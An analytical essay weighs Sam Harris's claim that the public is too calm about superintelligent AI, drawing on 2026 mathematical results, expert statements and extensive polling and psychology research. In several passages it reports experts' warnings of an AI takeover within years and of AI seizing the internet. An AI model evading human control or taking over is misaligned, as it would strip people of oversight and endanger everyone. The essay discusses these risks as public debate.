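There is a similar gap after the first premise, which Ben Chugg, a podcaster with a background in machine learning, discusses in a conversation quoted by The Deep Dish. Harris had argued on his podcast that since the brain is doing something, neural networks must be able to do it. Neural networks are universal function approximators, which roughly means that for any function, some network approximates it as closely as you like. But a suitable network can exist without anyone knowing how to find it. Deutsch, who is certain that machines can have general intelligence, likewise told Pinker that we don't know how to write the program.

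The results of 2026 have settled part of this. In November the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved with AI. In December djbinder, an analyst writing on LessWrong, published *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. Gains like these aren't shrinking, and AI's mathematical ability plainly isn't capped at human level. When the blogger replied to the talk, he could fairly say he saw "few signs of any genuinely original thought" from AI, but that is now false.

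Mathematics is a favourable case because a proof doesn't have to wait for an experiment. Pinker and Deutsch both told Walker that runaway AI is implausible because knowledge of the world comes from tests, such as clinical trials, which take time however fast the machine thinks. This is a good objection to Harris's claim about 20,000 years of work in a week, but it weakens his main argument much less, because that argument allows for slow progress. The proofs also don't show whether a machine with such abilities would be dangerous.

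### Fifty years, or three

The reassurance Harris heard most often in 2016 was the time-horizon objection, that superintelligence was 50 or 100 years off. Estimates have since changed. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia.

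Both men are making judgements and could be wrong. Superintelligence hasn't arrived, so someone who said in 2016 that it was fifty years away could still be right. But nobody can rely on that delay while people this well informed think the danger may be three years away. Anyone who still raises the objection also needs to answer Yudkowsky's question about what would make them start.

Deutsch gave a different reason for waiting. He told Walker that a safety researcher for general AI is like a safety researcher for starships, since nobody knows what technology a starship would use. He also saw no sign that general AI was near. The comparison was already doubtful in 2023, and it's weaker now that researchers can run experiments on the machines that prove theorems. Deutsch could say that these machines still aren't creative in his sense, but he would then have to explain what a proof of the Riemann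 hypothesis lacks, when Pinker had been willing to call ChatGPT creative based on a poem about electrons.

Pinker objects that figures like Hubinger's have no sound basis. He told Walker that putting a number on one's confidence can be useful, and that forecasters who do it tend to beat pundits who don't. But where our ignorance is spectacular, he said, it amounts to "picking numbers at random". Deutsch thinks that offering any number loses the argument, because if you say one in a million, your opponent will answer that this is far too high for the end of civilisation and that you must therefore do everything he asks.

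Deutsch is right to resist multiplying by infinity, which would justify almost any demand. Hubinger isn't doing that, however, because a one in ten chance of extinction would be alarming without it. Pinker's point is fair, but it doesn't support calm, because if we know too little to say 10 per cent, we also know too little to say that the chance is negligible. Harris's shock that developers accept such odds and keep building doesn't depend on the odds being right.

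### Explaining the other side away

Harris's claim that people are calm because killer robots are fun is a debunking explanation, one that traces an attitude to something other than good reasons. It can't show by itself that the calm is mistaken. A man who is late for a train may decide that a bridge is safe because he wants to cross it. The bridge may be safe, but his confidence isn't evidence either way, so someone has to inspect it. The Substack author joshdmay, writing about intellectuals who criticise AI, makes the same point that finding motivated reasoning behind an argument doesn't refute it.

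Calling calm people dishonest does not refute their arguments either. The blogger Scott Alexander had challenged Pinker to a debate on AI, and Pinker answered with a polite public letter. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that he had proposed the debate because he thought Pinker's public writing on the subject was "dishonorable". Even if it were, Pinker's arguments could still be good.

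Sceptics explain away the fear just as readily. Pinker suspects people of anthropomorphising AI by assuming that a machine would want what they'd want in its place. The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of extinction on the public. In his view, the companies cultivate a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond the rest of us, and claiming that the product is dangerous makes them look like geniuses. He was writing after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ball was dismayed that hardly anyone had asked where such claims come from, and that most people assumed the builders must know best.

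Ball's explanation weakens that assumption, because if the industry gains from being feared, its employees' fear is weaker evidence than it seems. He also objects to the idea that technical progress is practically a law of nature. This objection applies directly to Harris, who accompanies his second premise with the remark that there's no brake to pull. A company that wants to keep building would like everyone to believe that.

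Ball's account of where the fear came from fits the facts badly. He mentions Bostrom's 2014 book, Stephen Hawking's warnings and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and none of these people was selling AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely, and Coxon gave up his job. Harris wasn't in the industry. But if Ball is right about the fear and Harris is right about the calm, neither attitude is evidence of whether AI is dangerous, and Harris's argument has to be judged on its premises.

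### Accepting the danger and distrusting alarm

Some people agree with much of what Harris says about the danger but don't want more fear. According to the summary at the head of Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), AI's dangers are real but "doomerism may be counterproductive". Two months later, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker again distinguished AI safety from AI doom. This distinction lets him support safety work while rejecting predictions of extinction.

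Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is much more worried about AI than Pinker, but he too has warned against "doomerism". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he used the word for both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices got the most attention when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, and he thought this had produced a backlash. By 2026 politicians were talking mostly about AI's opportunities, although in his view the real danger was considerably closer than before.

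Amodei says that frightened people made it harder to do anything about the danger, though he doesn't deny that fear fits it. His claim is about whether fear is useful, and Harris has never offered much evidence to the contrary. Amodei's evidence is one episode in which many other factors were at work, including the chance to make a great deal of money. He also runs one of the companies in the race, so Harris's complaint about people who accept terrible odds and keep building applies to him.

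In September 2026 Amodei published another essay, which called for laboratories and governments to cooperate on "pacing" the most advanced AI and to let in more outside observers. Franzen reports that he also warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, which seems hard to tell people without alarming them.

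## Whether the public is calm, and what explains its response

In 2016 Harris assumed, without survey evidence, that people were calm about AI. Pollsters have since asked about AI many times, but their results are easy to misread. A person can believe AI is dangerous without feeling afraid, be afraid but care more about paying the rent, or care a great deal without doing anything. Most pollsters ask about belief, or about a vaguer "concern" that mixes belief with fear.

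The press also confuses belief with fear. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults from that September. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 per cent were almost certain that it could. These answers are beliefs about the risk, and none of the figures in the article shows that anybody is terrified.

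### Belief

Many people believe in the danger, but how many say so depends heavily on the wording of the question. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53 per cent said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Sixty-three per cent thought it likely that people would lose control of AI. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 61 per cent in the same poll thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". Since 63 and 61 add up to 124, at least 24 per cent must have called both likely. The two views can be reconciled, because something can be hard to control without being intelligent, as a virus is, but the overlap suggests that many people were agreeing with whatever sounded plausible.

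Only 27 per cent of registered voters called extinction from AI likely in a poll of 3,008 conducted in late May and early June 2026 for The Argument, an American magazine (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). People agree much more readily that there is a moderate chance something *could* happen than that it is likely, so the gap between this figure and Politico's two-thirds doesn't show that millions of people changed their minds over the summer.

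Our World in Data notes that surveys rarely repeat the same question about AI over time, but YouGov has done so. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might wipe out humanity. Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, 46 per cent in all. The total was 43 per cent in November 2023. By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36 per cent, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and YouGov found it rising again between March and June 2025. Gallup (2026) recorded a similar dip on a broader question. The share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026.

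The fall during 2023 and 2024 is the best sign in these polls of the fading concern that Sam Harris described in December 2025, since it happened while AI was improving quickly and the warnings continued. But concern later rose again, which doesn't fit well with his idea that people simply get used to each new machine. In the late 2024 poll, concern was higher, at 49 per cent, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. That fits Tristan Harris's view that most people lack the facts, although people who worry about AI may also read more about it.

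AI experts are generally less worried about AI than the public. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, 51 per cent of the public but only 15 per cent of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI. But when Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 about the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, gave it at least one chance in ten. A good many of the people whose calm puzzles Harris therefore expect AI to go well but also think there is a fair chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

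### Fear

Few pollsters ask what people feel, but in the spring of 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults to choose any words from a list that described how they felt about advances in AI. The most common answers were "cautious" (54 per cent) and "concerned" (47 per cent). Twenty-three per cent chose "scared", while only 16 per cent chose "excited" and 11 per cent "indifferent".

Harris predicted that most of his listeners would find the danger "kind of cool", but this public doesn't seem to be enjoying itself. He could reply that the question was about advances in AI, not about being killed by it. Still, if he was right that people aren't very frightened, they seem more cautious than amused.

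British respondents sounded more afraid. In April 2026 King's College London (2026) asked 2,000 people aged 16 and over whether they agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI", and 41 per cent did. The difference may come from the method, since people agree with a statement more readily than they pick "scared" from a list. Respondents didn't say in either survey what they were afraid of, which could range from phone fraud to the end of the world.

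Many people also expect AI to affect mainly other people. In the same American survey, 61 per cent thought it would affect society a lot, but only 19 per cent thought it would affect their own lives a lot. Sixty-four per cent expected it to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 36 per cent of those in work were concerned about their own job or pay. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 found a similar gap. Forty-nine per cent considered AI very or extremely risky for society, and 35 per cent for the average American. This is a reasonable way to think about unemployment, which affects some people and not others. But extinction would affect everyone, so anyone who expects it and also expects their own life to go on much as before hasn't connected the two beliefs. That would be very close to what Harris means by a failure of intuition,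 though these surveys can't show how many such people there are.

### Priority and action

In The Argument's poll, voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to name it as one of their top two issues. Overall, 6 per cent of voters named it. While 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely, 25 per cent thought it likely and didn't name AI, which leaves only about 2 per cent who did both. That works out at roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else.

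This is stronger evidence for Harris than any he has offered, because these voters accept the conclusion and it seems to make no difference. It doesn't prove his case, though. With only two places on the list, a voter who expects extinction in three hundred years has little reason to put it above this month's bills. Some of the 27 per cent may also have said "likely" without much thought. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affect their lives. He compared it to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened.

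Many more people call AI an important problem when they can rate each problem separately instead of choosing between them. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey centre, polled 2,140 adults in September 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about as many said the same of protecting workers. They also spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

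Extinction also ranks below other worries about technology. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41 per cent of respondents were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84 per cent were concerned about misinformation and 83 per cent about privacy. In 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did.

Many people support doing something about AI. In the AP-NORC sample, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In early October, most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that the Trump administration and Congress weren't taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, 2026, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*), much the same complaint Harris had made about the public ten years earlier.

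But people can approve of a policy in a survey without acting on it, and in practice they mostly use AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48 per cent of daily users were worried about AI. Giving up a chatbot wouldn't make anyone noticeably safer, so it would be unfair to call their continued use indifference. Voting is the obvious thing for a worried citizen to do, but 39 per cent of the AP-NORC sample trusted neither party to handle AI well. People who are frightened but see nothing useful to do may therefore look calm.

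### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million people. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger then replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Within days, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. These events are an unusually good test of whether a public signal from credible people can make worry respectable.

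Hardly anyone had taken the right measurements beforehand. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 38 per cent of them very concerned. That is far above any figure in YouGov's series, but the wording is different, and "could potentially threaten" is easy to agree with. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Fifty-three per cent said more harm, down from 55 per cent in March. The big change had come earlier, with Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) putting the March figure 11 points above that of April 2025.

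The one clean before-and-after comparison shows no effect, but it used a question that has little to do with extinction. Fear of extinction may still have jumped in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, suggests some increase. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than end it. Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 per cent).

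The political divide has changed more clearly. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures are now 61 and 44 per cent. Rutgers found a similar switch in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, before Coxon resigned, that confidence fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans.

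Harris's explanations can't easily account for this split between conservatives and liberals. They have seen the same films, and a defect in how human beings sense danger ought to affect both. A simpler explanation is that people take their cue from politicians they trust, and President Trump has cited China in arguing against slowing down. Still, 60 per cent of Trump voters and 70 per cent of Kamala Harris voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate chance of destruction.

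Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centres became a prominent issue in major races as the midterm elections approached. The main objections were practical. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72 per cent citing electricity costs and 64 per cent water, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). These are problems people could expect to face themselves, which fits Jain's explanation. There is no evidence that respondents mentioned electricity bills because they found that easier than mentioning the end of the world, though some might have.

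### What the experiments can explain

Yudkowsky's smoky room comes from a real experiment. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students at Columbia University fill in a questionnaire while smoke came through a vent in the wall. Of 24 students who sat alone, 18 reported the smoke within six minutes. When two accomplices sat with the student and ignored the smoke, only one student in ten reported it. In groups of three real participants, someone reported it in three groups out of eight.

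The students who kept quiet said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire, and suggested steam, air conditioning and even "truth gas". Other people's calm seems to have changed what they believed rather than made them hide their fear. If AI worked the same way, few people would believe in the danger, but polls show that many do. Pluralistic ignorance may still keep believers quiet, in which case they should underestimate how many others are worried. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found in 2022 that Americans underestimated support for major climate policies, guessing about 40 per cent when it was between 66 and 80 per cent. No published study appears to have tested this for worry about extinction from AI, although it would take only one extra question in a poll.

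Another common explanation is scope insensitivity, the tendency for feelings to grow little as the number of victims grows. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group heard that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. The researchers described even the largest number as only about 2 per cent of the bird population, which may have made the three cases seem alike. Scope insensitivity could explain why eight billion deaths don't feel a thousand times worse than eight million. It can't explain calm, because people offered a fair amount even to save the smallest number of birds. It also can't explain why AI would frighten people less than a famine with the same death toll.

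In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a world without a catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Only 23 per cent thought the difference between the last two was bigger than the difference between the first two. The others seem to have been thinking about the people who would die and not about the generations that would never exist. When the researchers added that humanity would otherwise go on to a utopian future, 77 per cent considered extinction uniquely bad. Again, the finding applies to asteroids and plagues as much as to AI. It also doesn't show indifference, since participants thought extinction should be prevented and considered the death of 80 per cent nearly as terrible.

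No direct test of Harris's own explanation, that science fiction makes the danger fun, is easy to find. Such a test would check whether an argument about AI frightens people less after they watch a film about killer robots or are reminded of one. The nearest study suggests the opposite. In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and that reminding the keenest science fiction fans of the films strengthened their opposition. Opposing a weapon isn't the same as fearing superintelligence, and people who dislike such weapons may choose different films, but the study doesn't support the idea that the films make people relax.

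Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi came closer to testing whether warnings work. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in *PNAS* in 2025, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater worry throughout. So extinction warnings don't seem to distract people from present problems, as critics often allege they do. That the warnings had some effect counts slightly against Harris's argument, though reporting more concern just after reading a headline is far from the fear he wanted.

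### The famine comparison and climate change

Harris supposed that people would never take the prospect of a global famine in their grandchildren's time, perhaps caused by climate change, as lightly as they take AI. The public's response to climate change makes that doubtful. Scientists have warned about it for decades, much of the harm lies in the future, and nobody finds crop failure entertaining. In a spring 2023 survey by Yale and George Mason universities, 66 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat worried about global warming and 30 per cent were very worried. Quinnipiac's figures for worry about AI and human survival, 73 and 38 per cent, are if anything higher, although the questions and the years differ.

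Climate change, like AI, ranks low among the public's priorities. When Pew asked Americans in January 2023 which issues should be a top priority for the president and Congress, 37 per cent chose climate change, which put it 17th out of 21. People worry about it and support action in surveys, but they care more about other issues. Climate change isn't fun to think about, so the fun of imagining killer robots isn't needed to explain the same response to AI. It would be enough that the danger seems distant and abstract and that people see nothing obvious to do about it.

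Harris has a partial answer. His imaginary audience was convinced that famine was very probable, whereas many people who worry about climate change expect something milder. A fair test would be to tell one group that famine will probably kill most of humanity in fifty years and another that AI will, give both the same odds and equally good reasons, and measure how frightened each group is. This would be cheap to run, but no one appears to have done it.
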